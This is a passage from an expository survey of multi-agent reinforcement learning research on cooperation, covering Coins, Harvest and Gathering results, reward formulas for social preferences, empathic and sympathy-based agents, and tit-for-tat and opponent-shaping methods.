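Psychologists explain differences in human cooperation partly by trust, emotion and social value orientation. Leibo and colleagues state that their agents have no internal variables that directly correspond to these. Because the agents' learning method is a leading candidate for how animals form habits, the researchers interpret their model as covering only cooperation that arises "by habit".

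### Own reward and summed reward in Coins

In Gathering, the researchers varied the environment and the learner, but always rewarded each agent only for its own apples. In Coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich varied the reward and kept the environment and the learner fixed. They ran 100 replicates of 40,000 games each, with about 500 steps per game. Agents trained on their own reward learned to take every coin, while agents trained on the summed reward learned to take only coins of their own colour.

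The researchers then ran 1,000 games for each combination of trained agents. The table gives the average score of the agent named on the left.

| | Partner trained on the sum | Partner trained on its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on the sum | 68 | −56 |
| Agent trained on its own reward | 109 | 2 |

This payoff matrix is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same form as the empirical matrices of Gathering. An agent that takes every coin scores 109 instead of 68 if its partner takes only coins of its own colour, and 2 instead of −56 if its partner also takes every coin. When only one agent takes every coin, it gains 41 compared with mutual cooperation and its partner loses 124. That ratio of about one to three is the same as when an agent takes a single coin that its owner would otherwise have collected.

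Two agents trained on their own rewards end up with 2 points each when 68 were available, so they do poorly even by that measure. This is partly because neither can improve its score by changing its behaviour alone, and partly because their networks get only the current board as input. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that an agent without memory cannot sustain cooperation in this game, because it cannot tell from the board whether its partner took its coins earlier.

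Memory alone did not make agents cooperate reliably. The same researchers trained agents on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent could see both players' last moves. The game had a 5% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted about 20 rounds on average. The agents could have learned tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move, and each training game even began as though both had just cooperated. But the learning process reached mutual defection more easily, and cooperation emerged reliably only when the researchers lowered the payoff for exploiting a cooperator so far that the game was no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

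The two training signals also produce different behavior outside gridworlds. Lerer and Peysakhovich changed the scoring of the video game Pong so that a player who scores gets 1 and the opponent loses 2. Agents trained on their own rewards tried to score and averaged −7 each. Agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards hit the ball gently back and forth and averaged −1.

### Newer results in Coins

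Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *SocialJax*, a library of fast multi-agent environments, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that improves the policy directly in small steps. In Coins, agents trained on their own reward had a return of 39, and agents trained on a common reward had 164.

The library also reports that own-reward agents took about 101 coins of their own colour, and common-reward agents about 164. Each coin of the other colour lowers the combined reward by 1, so if the coin counts and combined rewards describe the same kind of run, the own-reward agents took about 62 coins of the other colour (101 − 62 = 39). In that case, both kinds of agent collected almost the same total number of coins, 163 and 164, and 62% of the coins the own-reward agents took were their own colour.

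Players who ignored colour would take coins of their own colour about 50% of the time. The excess over that need not come from concern for the other player. In this version, several coins can be on the board at once, so an agent has to choose which to go for. Red gets 1 point for taking any coin and loses 2 when Blue takes a red one. If Blue takes everything it can reach, Red will probably lose 2 points by leaving a red coin, so taking it leaves Red 3 points better off. Taking a blue coin gains Red only 1 point. A Red that gives Blue's reward no weight should therefore prefer red coins when the two are equally close.

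*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* uses the share of own-colour coins as a measure of cooperation to compare training methods in Coins, with 20 runs for each method. The baseline is a plain learner that trains on its own reward. The highest shares came from two methods in which agents pass rewards or penalties to each other. The comparison shows that these methods change behaviour, but a share above one-half is not in itself evidence that an agent is leaving coins for the other agent.

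Guo and colleagues' newer results conflict with Lerer and Peysakhovich's older table on one point. Guo and colleagues mixed agents from the two kinds of training and list Coins among the games where an agent earns more by cooperating if everyone else does. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's games, the agent that took everything from a cooperator earned more, 109 against 68. The two versions differ in their boards and in how coins appear, but neither difference obviously explains the reversal. In both sets of results, an agent loses reward by cooperating with a taker.

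### Harvesting until nothing is left

In Commons Harvest, often called Harvest, taking apples can also do lasting damage. In Guo and colleagues' version, an empty square has a 0.025 chance of growing an apple if at least three apples are nearby, 0.005 if there are two, 0.001 if there is one, and zero if there are none. Taking one of three neighbouring apples can therefore cut the chance of regrowth by 80%.

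Seven agents played in three layouts. The open layout has no internal walls. The closed layout has two rooms, each with a single entrance that an agent can guard with a beam. In the partnership layout, each room has two entrances, so guarding it takes two agents.

| Game | Return, own reward | Return, common reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 164 |
| Harvest, open | 67 | 420 |
| Harvest, closed | 71 | 338 |
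| Harvest, partnership | 69 | 342 |

On the open board, the measure of remaining apples was 0.9 for own-reward agents and 23.7 for common-reward agents. A single own-reward agent among restrained ones was enough to do severe damage there, because it usually took the last apple in a patch. The restrained agents then tended to harvest even less. In the closed layout, severe damage took more than one own-reward agent, because a lone one that had emptied its room still had to find its way into the other room.

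*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) shows the same collapse happening during training. It includes plain actor-critic agents, which learn a policy together with an estimate of future reward. Their total reward in Harvest climbed steeply to a peak and then dropped to a much lower level. A likely reason is that unskilled agents leave apples standing by accident, which lets the patches regrow, but they strip the patches as they get better at collecting.

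Whether agents recover after the collapse depends on the learning method. In the original experiments of Perolat and colleagues, the total reward later recovered. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) reproduces the collapse and recovery with deep Q-networks, the neural-network form of Q-learning that the original agents also used. Its PPO agents kept over-harvesting through prolonged training and never recovered, and changing the algorithm's settings did not help. Both kinds of agent received 1 for each apple and nothing else, so the reward alone does not determine how agents behave at the end of training.

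*Gossip Agents* (2026) describes three stages in the earlier results. The agents explore, then over-harvest, and finally use the time-out beam to keep some of the others off the board. The apples can regrow because fewer agents are collecting at any time, so a recovery in the number of apples does not mean that the agents have learned restraint.

Researchers still use Gathering itself. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses a version with about 120 places where apples grow, but it studies policies that language models write as programs.

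### How the press described Gathering

DeepMind announced the 2017 experiments in a blog post, *Understanding Agent Cooperation*. In it, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) wrote that as apples become fewer, agents learn that "it may be better" to tag each other. They compared trained agents to "homo economicus", the rational and self-interested person of economic theory. A quick reader could think that the same two agents began tagging each other as the apples ran out.

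The paper compares agents trained under different fixed conditions. It reports no measurement of a peaceful agent becoming aggressive when its supply falls, although several outlets described the result that way. ScienceAlert reported that the agents became aggressive as soon as the apples "began to dwindle", and that DeepMind's system chooses aggressive strategies when it "feels like it's about to lose". But an agent cannot lose in Gathering. Its reward counts only its own apples, whether or not the other agent has more, and it observes a window of coloured squares that shows no scores.

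In the paper, "highly aggressive" means frequent use of the beam. HuffPost UK's *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* treated the phrase as describing a character trait and presented the result as an insight into the "psychology" of selfish machines. The experiments could not support the comparison in TechRadar's headline, *Google's latest AI tests show computers are just as selfish as humans*, because no humans played.

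The result on network size caused the most alarm. The graph in the blog post by Leibo and colleagues shows that both sizes of network used their beams more as scarcity increased, and that the larger one used them more throughout. ScienceAlert nevertheless wrote that aggression appeared only in the more complex agents and that the "less intelligent" ones left their beams unused. Both networks were also very small, and the default one had two hidden layers of 32 units. Business Standard called the finding chilling too, but explained that aiming a beam is the harder skill in Gathering and cooperation the harder one in Wolfpack. It also quoted Leibo's view that the environment strongly affects whether agents cooperate or compete.

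Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, objected to the whole discussion. He argued that an agent in a game that allows shooting will shoot when that is an efficient way to win, not out of fear or reflex, so we learn "nothing at all" from the experiment. He was right that nobody should have expected the agents to hold back when training gave them no reason to learn to. But "efficient" poorly describes two agents that earn 2 points each in Coins when they could have earned 68, or seven agents that strip an orchard in the first part of an episode.

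In Coins, agents trained on one reward signal took coins of every colour, while agents trained on another kept to their own. The board, network and learning method were the same, so the reward signal caused the difference. Gathering shows that an own-reward signal doesn't produce aggression by itself. Agents trained among plentiful apples seldom fire, while those trained among scarce apples fire more often, even though both are rewarded only for their own apples.

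## What changes when the other agent's reward is given weight?

In the Coins and Harvest experiments, an agent's training objective included either its own reward alone or everyone's rewards weighted equally. A designer can also choose a weight in between, or write an objective that depends on how the agent's reward compares with the others'. Researchers who do this know what the training signal contains, so they can change it and watch how behaviour responds.

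### Three formulas for social preferences

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, write three common social preferences in one notation. Each agent *j* has a running total *x*ⱼ of its rewards in the current episode, in which older rewards gradually fade. Agent *i* learns from its own reward plus a social term F. With *N* agents, and with x̄ as the average of the other agents' totals, the three versions of F are:

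- Added benevolence: F = α x̄
- Social value orientation: F = α (cos φ × *x*ᵢ + sin φ × x̄)
- Inequity aversion: F = −α/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0)

The sums run over all the other agents. A benevolent agent gains reward when the others' average reward goes up. Social value orientation uses the angle introduced earlier, here written φ. An inequity-averse agent loses reward when the agents' total rewards differ, with α as the penalty for having less than another agent and β as the penalty for having more.

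In Coins, these formulas lead to different choices about the same coin. In the earlier example, Red can take a blue coin, in which case Red would gain 1 and Blue would lose 2. Counting only that step, taking the coin is worth 1 − 2α to a benevolent Red, which gives the threshold of α = 1/2 derived earlier.

Under social value orientation, Red still favors its own reward at φ = 45 degrees, even though the social term weights both players equally. The formula adds the social term to Red's own reward, which therefore appears twice. With α = 1, Red's reward has a total weight of 1.71 and Blue's has 0.71. Blue's reward counts 0.41 times as much as Red's, so Red takes the coin.

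An inequity-averse Red's choice depends on the score. If the players are level, taking the coin puts Red 3 points ahead and is worth 1 − 3β, so Red leaves it if β is above 1/3. If Red is at least 3 points behind, taking the coin closes the gap by 3 and is worth 1 + 3α, so Red always takes it. The same agent would look considerate early in a game and greedy later, and no single weight on Blue's reward describes its choices.

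### Empathic DQN: swapping places

All three formulas use the other agents' rewards, which an agent can rarely observe outside a simulation. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) proposed an early way around this problem. Their robot estimates how well off another agent is by imagining itself in that agent's place. It has one network that estimates its own future reward, as in ordinary Q-learning, and a second, empathic network that also takes into account how well off the other agent is. The empathic network chooses the robot's moves.

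1. The robot takes the action that the empathic network rates highest, apart from occasional random moves.
2. It receives its own reward, and the program updates the ordinary network.
3. The program constructs an imaginary board on which the robot and the other agent have swapped positions.
4. The ordinary network rates the imaginary board. Its highest rating stands in for the value of the other agent's situation.
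5. The program moves the empathic network's estimate towards a weighted average of the two:

target = σ × (reward + γ × best value on the real board) + (1 − σ) × γ × best value on the swapped board

σ is the selfishness parameter and γ is the discount factor. At σ = 1, the method is ordinary Q-learning. At σ = 0.5, the other agent's situation counts as much as the robot's own, and at σ = 0.25, it counts three times as much.

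Both values in the formula come from the ordinary network. The robot therefore considers the other agent's situation only one step ahead, and values everything after that as if the robot would act only for itself. It also assumes that the other agent wants the same things it does. Bussmann and colleagues limit the method to rewards for which this assumption is plausible, such as physical harm.

One test of this approach puts a robot in a room with a cat that wanders at random. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each step it stays in working order, up to 500 steps. When the two collide, the one that was above or to the right harms the other. This ends the episode if the robot is harmed and removes the cat from the room if the cat is. The robot's reward doesn't include the cat's welfare, but the robot can learn that being hit is bad for itself and apply this to the cat by evaluating the situation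 with their positions swapped.

Over five runs of each setting, robots with a lower σ harmed the cat less often. They also learned more slowly and survived for less time, though they eventually learned to survive without harming it. Bussmann and colleagues explain that the cat was the only danger in the room, so a robot that harmed it was safe for the rest of the episode. Harming the cat was a means of survival, much as tagging a rival in Gathering was a means of getting apples. How often a robot harms the cat will depend on both σ and how dangerous the cat is.

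### Nine batteries

The second task comes closer to having a contested reward. A robot and a randomly moving human share a board with nine batteries. The first battery an agent collects is worth 1.0 to it, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. Each agent's count is separate, so a robot with eight batteries would get 0.2 from the ninth, while a human with none would get 1.0 from it.

A robot that takes all nine earns 5.4, and the human earns nothing. If the robot takes five and the human takes four, the robot earns 4.0 and the human earns 3.4, for a total of 7.4. Bussmann and colleagues measure equality as twice the smaller score divided by the total, which is 0 when the robot takes everything and about 0.92 (2 × 3.4 / 7.4) for the five-four split.

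In the experiments, again with five runs per setting, less selfish robots collected fewer batteries. Equality was highest at σ = 0.5. The robot took many more batteries than the human at σ = 1 and fewer than the human at σ = 0.25.

Diminishing returns make this task more informative than a single coin. Suppose that the human would eventually collect every battery the robot left, and that the robot gives the human's reward a weight of *w* relative to its own. The best number for the robot to take then falls as *w* rises:

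| Weight on the human, *w* | Batteries the robot takes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| 1/2 | 6 or 7 |
| 1 | 4 or 5 |
| 3 | 1 or 2 |

The number of batteries the robot takes would narrow its weight on the human's reward only to a range. A robot that took exactly five could have any weight between 5/7 and 1. The number is even harder to interpret because the actual human in the task moves at random and may never reach the batteries the robot leaves.

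### Inferring what the other agent wants

Swapping places fails if the two agents have different rewards. A robot that collects green pellets would evaluate the other agent's position by looking for green pellets there, even if the other agent collects only red ones. In *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues, 2022), the learning agent instead infers the other's reward from its behaviour, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning.

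The Sympathy agent watches another agent that follows a fixed policy, and trains a network to predict its moves. It treats the network's outputs as the other agent's action values. An action value in Q-learning includes the discounted value of what follows, so the Sympathy agent subtracts that part to estimate the other agent's reward. It then learns from a weighted average of its own reward and this estimate. A formula recalculates the weight from both agents' action values, so the Sympathy agent is more selfish in some situations than in others.

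A model can predict the other agent's moves correctly and still get the size of its rewards wrong, since doubling every reward leaves the best move unchanged. Sympathy rescales its estimates to match the overall size of the learner's own rewards, but they can still be badly off. *EMOTE*, by Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues (2023), replaces the network that models the other agent. It passes the board that the other agent sees through an "imagination network", which alters it, and gives the altered board to a copy of the learner's own value network. Training adjusts the imagination network so that the learner's preferred move on the altered board matches the move the other agent made, while keeping changes to the board as small as possible.

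For example, the other agent might move left towards a red pellet when the learner is rewarded only for green ones. The imagination network can turn the red pellet green, so that the learner would make the same move. The learner then uses its own value for approaching a green pellet as its estimate of the other agent's value for approaching the red one, which puts both agents' values on the same scale. A person can also inspect the altered board to see what the learner has inferred.

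Senadeera and colleagues tried this in four small gridworlds. In two of them, the other agent or one of its pellets is behind a closed door. Only the learner can open the door, by stepping on a button that reduces its reward by 1. Agents using EMOTE opened the door often and still collected their own pellets. In the other two games, the agents can harm each other, and the learner receives a reward of 10 for harming the other agent after pressing a button. Agents using EMOTE harmed the other agent less often than Sympathy agents and agents trained only on their own reward did.

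The Sympathy agent's objective always included the other agent's reward, but its estimate of that reward was sometimes wrong. In one of the harm games, it failed to infer that being harmed is bad for the other agent, and it harmed the other agent about as often as a selfish agent did. In one of the door games, it wrongly inferred that the other agent disliked having the door open, and opened it less often.

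### Judging others by one's own rewards

Mohamed and colleagues apply the idea of imagining oneself in the other's place to groups in which every agent is learning. During training, an agent sees the other agents' observations and actions but never their rewards. It trains a model to predict its own reward from its observation, its action and its next observation. It then applies this model to another agent's step to estimate the reward it would have received in that agent's place. This works because every observation is centred on the agent that makes it.

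Training can use the estimates in two ways. In "self-referenced reward", the agent calculates the social term F from them and adds it to its own reward. In "self-referenced advantage", the agent's reward doesn't change, but the estimates affect how strongly training reinforces each action. The reward method usually includes a look-ahead, which credits another agent with the reward it is about to earn as well as what it has already earned.

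The researchers compared these agents with two other kinds, all trained with PPO. Plain agents had no social term, and true-reward agents calculated the social term from other agents' actual rewards. For each kind, the researchers chose the settings using three random seeds, then trained new agents on eight more.

#### The three games

Escape Room is a game for five agents, with no grid to move around. At each step, each agent stays put, pulls a lever or stands at a door. An agent that pulls loses 1. If at least three agents pull at once, every agent at the door receives 10, so the best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. An agent that counts only its own reward has no reason to pull. Suppose two agents are pulling and two are at the door. If the fifth agent also pulls, it loses 1 and raises the average reward of the other four by 5. A benevolent agent therefore gains by pulling if α, the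 weight it gives to that average, is above 0.2.

Five agents play Clean Up, where cleaning the river earns nothing, and seven play Commons Harvest, where the beam now takes 1 from the agent that fires it and 50 from the agent it hits. Mohamed and colleagues report the total return, the return of the poorest agent, and Nash welfare, a geometric mean that drops towards zero if any agent ends up with nothing.

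#### Totals and shares

In Escape Room, plain agents never learned to pull the lever. Benevolent agents with true rewards reached the optimum of 17, as did inequity-averse agents with their own estimates. Benevolent agents with their own estimates averaged 15.7. Agents using social value orientation with estimates in the reward reached only about half the optimum, because their tuned weight was too small for the others' gain to outweigh the penalty for pulling.

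The table gives the results for the other two games. "Own estimates" refers to the better of the two methods for each preference. For inequity aversion, this is the reward method with look-ahead, and for benevolence, it is self-referenced advantage.

| Social preference | Clean Up, total | Clean Up, poorest agent | Harvest, total | Harvest, poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 248 | 5 | 211 | 27.9 |
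| Benevolence, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Benevolence, own estimates | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 8.5 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity aversion, own estimates | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0.3 |

In Clean Up, every social preference in the table raised the group's total to at least three times that of the plain agents. But benevolence with true rewards split the group into eaters and cleaners. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. All five agents had the same formula with the same weight, but an observer who watched a single episode might have called the cleaners selfless and the richest agent a freeloader.

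The formula allows this because it adds up outcomes regardless of who receives them. Inequity aversion penalizes differences between the agents' outcomes. When it used the agents' own estimates, they shared both apples and cleaning almost equally. With true rewards and a strong penalty for being ahead, the agents stopped eating. Mohamed and colleagues think this happened because an agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner. The look-ahead corrects for this. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

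The size of α is hard to interpret in these games because each reward stays in the running total for a while and counts at many later steps. With three agents in Clean Up, the benevolent agents with the highest total had an α of only 0.01. They collected 1,010 apples, compared with 373 for plain agents, and one of the three still got nothing.

In Commons Harvest, benevolence with true rewards tripled the total to 657 points, but one agent took about 560 of them. Inequity aversion with true rewards ended in beam fights on some runs, which can bring the total down to −1,935. Results varied enormously between runs. An agent that dislikes being behind can give up 1 point to make an agent that is ahead lose 50. This would look like spite to an observer, because the agent accepts a loss to cause a larger one, but under its formula, that larger loss has value only while the other agent is ahead.

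The researchers also trained control agents on a rescaled version of their own reward, with no information about the other agents. In Commons Harvest, these agents earned 302 in total, more than the plain agents, and ate their apples later in the episode. The lowest earner got 31, and the group's Nash welfare was the highest of any learner in the game. Agents that gave no weight to others' reward therefore still showed restraint and ended up with fairly even shares, and Mohamed and colleagues warn against treating high welfare in this game as evidence of cooperation.

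#### Who pays, and who can see

In Escape Room, three of the five agents have to give up reward by pulling a lever so that the other two can leave, and in the successful groups the same three did so in every episode. To share the loss more evenly, Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated returns over past episodes, and reduced the value of an agent's gains when it had been ahead. With five inequity-averse agents, even the worst-off agent then had a positive return on all eight seeds, but the total return fell from 17 to about 13. Exactly three agents pulled the lever at the first step in 18% of episodes, the rate expected from independent choices, so the agents were not taking turns in any organised way.

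When each agent could see only a 15-by-15 window, benevolent agents that used self-referenced advantage still cooperated in Clean Up. Inequity-averse agents that used the reward method with look-ahead earned nothing, although their estimates of the others' rewards correlated at 0.98 or better with the true values. The look-ahead caused this failure. Without it, the same agents collected 111 apples on average, and adding it to agents that knew the others' true rewards cut their harvest from 573 apples to none. With only part of the map in view, an agent misjudged the rewards the others were about to get and reacted to inequalities that did not exist.

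#### Apples that are worth more to some

So far, all agents received the same reward for the same outcome, so an agent that used its own rewards to estimate those of others could be right. Mohamed and colleagues then gave two of the five agents in Clean Up a reward of 2 for each apple instead of 1. An agent that receives 1 per apple now underestimates the rewards of two agents, and an agent that receives 2 overestimates the rewards of three.

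Agents that used their own estimates of rewards divided the returns more evenly than agents that used the true rewards. With estimates, the poorest agent earned 101 instead of 1 under benevolence, 121 instead of 16 under social value orientation, and 224 instead of 117 under inequity aversion. The group totals were similar.

No group gave more apples to the two agents that valued them more. Those two ate about as many as the others, so they ended up with about twice the return. The same was true when agents could see the true rewards, so errors in the estimated rewards made no difference to this result. This leaves open whether judging others by one's own values would mislead an agent that would otherwise respond to differences in how much others value apples. Testing that would require a preference that does respond to those differences, such as inequity aversion on true rewards with a strong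 penalty for being ahead.

### Paying an agent to let another eat

In Pihlakas's Food Sharing task, the designer gives weight to another agent's welfare more directly, through the cooperation score. When the reward includes that score, an agent gets a bonus each time the other agent eats. Agents also gain points for their own meals and lose points for moving.

The 2025 version of the benchmark reports scores, averaged over the two agents, for several learning methods. Each method was trained for about a million steps and tested over 100 trials. The open part of the board was five squares by five.

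| Agent | Layout changes each episode | Same layout throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | −87.5 | −87.6 |
| Best deep Q-network | −81.8 | −5.5 |
| Best PPO agent | −88.9 | −3.6 |
| Hand-written rules | 41.5 | 48.5 |

When the layout kept changing, the trained agents did about as badly as agents that moved at random. The total combines eating, hunger, movement and cooperation, so a low score doesn't show that the agents were greedy. It could come from one agent occupying the tile or from both failing to use it. The same kind of deep Q-network did learn to find food when it was alone on a changing board and had nothing else to balance. In Food Sharing, keeping the layout fixed raised the network's score by about 76 points under the same scoring rules, so much of the difference came from what the agents managed to learn. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, scored 11.4 on a changing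 layout, but Pihlakas could afford only one trial.

### Caring coefficients and the range of weights that fit

These experiments start with a known objective and observe the resulting behaviour. Someone who watches an unfamiliar agent has only the behaviour and would have to work back to the weight. *Be Considerate* shows how wide the range of possible weights can be. In it, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) give the learning agent a "caring coefficient" for itself and one for each other agent. For two agents that act at the same time, it learns from

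α₁ × own reward + α₂ × expected reward of the other agent

The other agent's reward is an expected value because the learner may have only a set of possible reward functions and the probability of each.

In one test, two agents each have to make a box in a factory that has only one key. The other agent follows fixed rules, and each agent loses points for the time it takes. The learner can leave with the key, return it on the way out, or let the other agent use it first. The researchers set α₁ to 1 and calculated the values of α₂ at which the learner's best policy changes.

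| Weight on the other, α₂ | What the learner does | Learner's reward | Other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on the way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Waits while the other agent goes first | −33 | −25 |

The two boundaries follow the same rule as the threshold for taking a coin. Returning the key lowers the learner's reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 90, so the learner does it if the weight exceeds 1/90. Waiting lowers the learner's reward by another 8 and raises the other agent's by 8, so the learner waits only if the weight exceeds 1. An observer who sees the learner return the key can conclude only that its weight is probably between 1/90 and 1, which means the learner might value the other agent's reward almost as much as its own or hardly at all.

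Even with the coefficients fixed, behaviour depends on how the objective combines the other agents' interests. In another example from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, an agent has finished playing with a doll and chooses where to leave it for the agents that come next. The example compares three objectives, all with a coefficient of 10 for the others. An agent that counts their average return leaves the doll near most of them. One that counts only the worst outcome puts it where the farthest agent's walk is as short as possible. If the objective penalises making anyone worse off than before but gives no credit for improvements, the agent leaves the doll where it found it.

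Giving a large weight to one agent's reward can also harm a third agent. The same work describes an agent that can take a shortcut through a neighbour's garden, which reduces the neighbour's reward by 20. The agent takes the shortcut when the neighbour's reward has no weight, and walks round when it has a weight of 1. With a weight of 10, the agent gives up 50 of its own reward to put up a fence that keeps everyone out, which forces a third agent to take the long way as well.

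Weights can also change during training. In *D3C*, Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022) describe agents that learn how to divide their rewards among themselves. Each agent starts by keeping nearly all of its own reward, tries small changes to the division, and moves away from any that are followed by a lower return. In Coins, these agents came close to the scores of agents trained on the sum of both rewards. In one run they learned to cooperate, went back to taking each other's coins for a while, and then cooperated again. Gemp and colleagues recorded the weights and found that both agents' weights shifted back towards their own rewards during the lapse.

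EMOTE comes closest to estimating how much the other agent values the learner's success. It inferred that the other agent's reward was near zero when the learner ate a pellet, which suggests indifference. But that estimate assumes that the two agents value analogous things to a similar degree. Using a different model of the other agent, Sympathy inferred a strongly positive value for pressing the door button in one layout and a slightly negative value in another.

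Giving the other agent's reward a negative weight sometimes makes no visible difference to behavior. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) varies the weights that agents place on themselves and on each other in a game where they repeatedly cooperate or defect. With the payoffs in that game, agents with a negative weight on the other, which gain from the other's loss, behaved almost exactly like purely self-interested ones. Similarly, in Coins, a spiteful Red takes a single blue coin just as an indifferent Red does. In the repeated game, agents with a negative weight on their own reward and a positive weight on the other's cooperated every time.

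## Does leaving a reward for another agent show concern for it?

Red leaves Blue's coins alone if it gives Blue's reward enough weight, but it can also leave them when it gives Blue's reward no weight. It may expect Blue to retaliate, or it may be too slow to reach the coins first. Earlier training may also have given it a preference for red coins unrelated to Blue.

### Leaving a coin to avoid retaliation

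If Blue plays tit-for-tat in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Red earns most by cooperating, even if it cares only about its own score. In a gridworld, Blue has no single move to copy, because a step to the left might lead to a coin or to nothing. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore designed approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which responds to how much the partner gains by not cooperating.

Suppose Blue has two policies, a cooperative one trained on the summed reward and a selfish one trained on Blue's own reward. Blue follows the cooperative policy at first and tracks Red's behaviour.

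1. Blue compares Red's action with the one the cooperative policy would have chosen in Red's place. If the two match, Red's debit for that step is zero.
2. If they differ, Blue simulates the next part of the game many times. In half the simulations, Red begins with the action it actually took, and in the other half it begins with the cooperative action. Both players cooperate from then on. The debit is the difference in Red's average reward between the two sets.
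3. Blue adds the debit to a running total and keeps cooperating while the total is below a threshold, T.
4. When the total passes T, Blue follows the selfish policy for *k* steps. It then returns to cooperation with the total reset to zero.

In symbols, the debit is

D = Q(s, action taken) − Q(s, cooperative action)

where Q is the reward Red can expect from state s onwards if it takes that action and both players cooperate afterwards. Blue chooses *k* so that the punishment costs Red more than α times the debit, with α greater than 1.

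For example, Red gains about 1 point by taking a blue coin. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's games, each agent averaged 66 more points when both cooperated than when both took everything. If a game lasts 500 steps, the average length in training, Red loses 66/500, or about 0.13 points per step, when both take everything. Blue would have to punish Red for at least eight steps to cancel the gain from one coin.

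Because the simulations are noisy, Blue may punish a cooperative partner by mistake. A high threshold T makes this less likely, but also lets Red take a little without being punished.

The tournament results show how this changes Red's incentives. The table gives Red's average score.

| Red's policy | Blue always cooperates | Blue plays approximate Markov tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its own colour | 68 | 65 |
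| Takes every coin | 109 | 32 |

If Red cares only about its own score, it should take Blue's coins in the first case and leave them in the second. Blue also protects itself. Against a partner that takes everything, it averages −14, while an agent that always cooperates averages −56.

The researchers also tested a stricter strategy, which switches permanently to the selfish policy after the partner's first unexpected action. Two agents using this strategy averaged only 2 points each, because it treated any unexpected step as defection, even though there are many harmless ways to walk to a coin. Measuring the partner's gain avoids this mistake, because a different route to the same result has a debit of about zero.

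In a further experiment, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new agent against a "teacher", a player with a fixed strategy of approximate Markov tit-for-tat. The new agent learned to cooperate from its own reward alone, which didn't include the teacher's gains or losses. This is a clear case of an agent leaving coins because doing so increases its own reward.

It is harder to say why the teacher leaves coins. Its cooperative policy came from a reward signal that counted both players' rewards, but the researchers wrote the rule for when it stops cooperating.

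#### What the players have to remember

Retaliation requires some record of the past, so players without memory cannot maintain cooperation in this version of Coins. The tit-for-tat agent stores two numbers, Red's running debit and the number of punishment steps left.

In other versions of the game, players can infer more about past moves from the current board. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, used a three-by-three board on which a collected coin reappears at the next step in a random place. If both players and a coin are on the same square, the players have almost certainly just collected the same coin, so one of them took a coin of the wrong colour. In the paper's tests, a network without memory did about as well as one with memory, and the researchers concluded that Coins is a poor benchmark for strategies that depend on memory.

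An agent can also cooperate conditionally without seeing its partner. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* describes Fishery, a game in which two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see across it. Fish start young on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 and a mature fish is worth 3, so the agents' combined reward is highest if each leaves young fish for the other.

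The conditional cooperator in this game tracks only its own total reward. It leaves the young fish while that total is above a threshold and catches everything otherwise. The threshold comes from simulated games and is slightly below what the agent would usually earn with a cooperative partner. An unlucky run with few fish could therefore make the agent start catching young fish too, even if its partner had left every one.

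### Shaping what the other player learns

An agent playing tit-for-tat responds to what its partner has done. In opponent shaping, an agent chooses its actions partly for their effect on what the other agent will learn. Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea in 2017 with a method called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA).

Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be Red's expected return and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) Blue's, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of their policies. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁ and treats θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent assumes that Blue is about to take a learning step, Δθ₂, towards a higher V₂. It tries to increase its own return after that step:

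V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂

Red can influence Δθ₂ because what Blue learns depends on how Red plays. This gives Red's update two terms:

change in θ₁ = δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

Here δ and η are the sizes of Red's and Blue's learning steps. The first term is ordinary learning. In the second, ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ measures how a change in Red's policy would redirect Blue's learning, and ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how Red's return would change with Blue's policy. For example, if Red lowers Blue's return from taking red coins, Blue's next learning step will move it towards leaving them, and Red will lose fewer points.

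Red tries to increase its own return. Blue's return appears in Red's update only because Red needs it to predict what Blue will learn. Someone reading the code could easily mistake this term for a weight on Blue's welfare.

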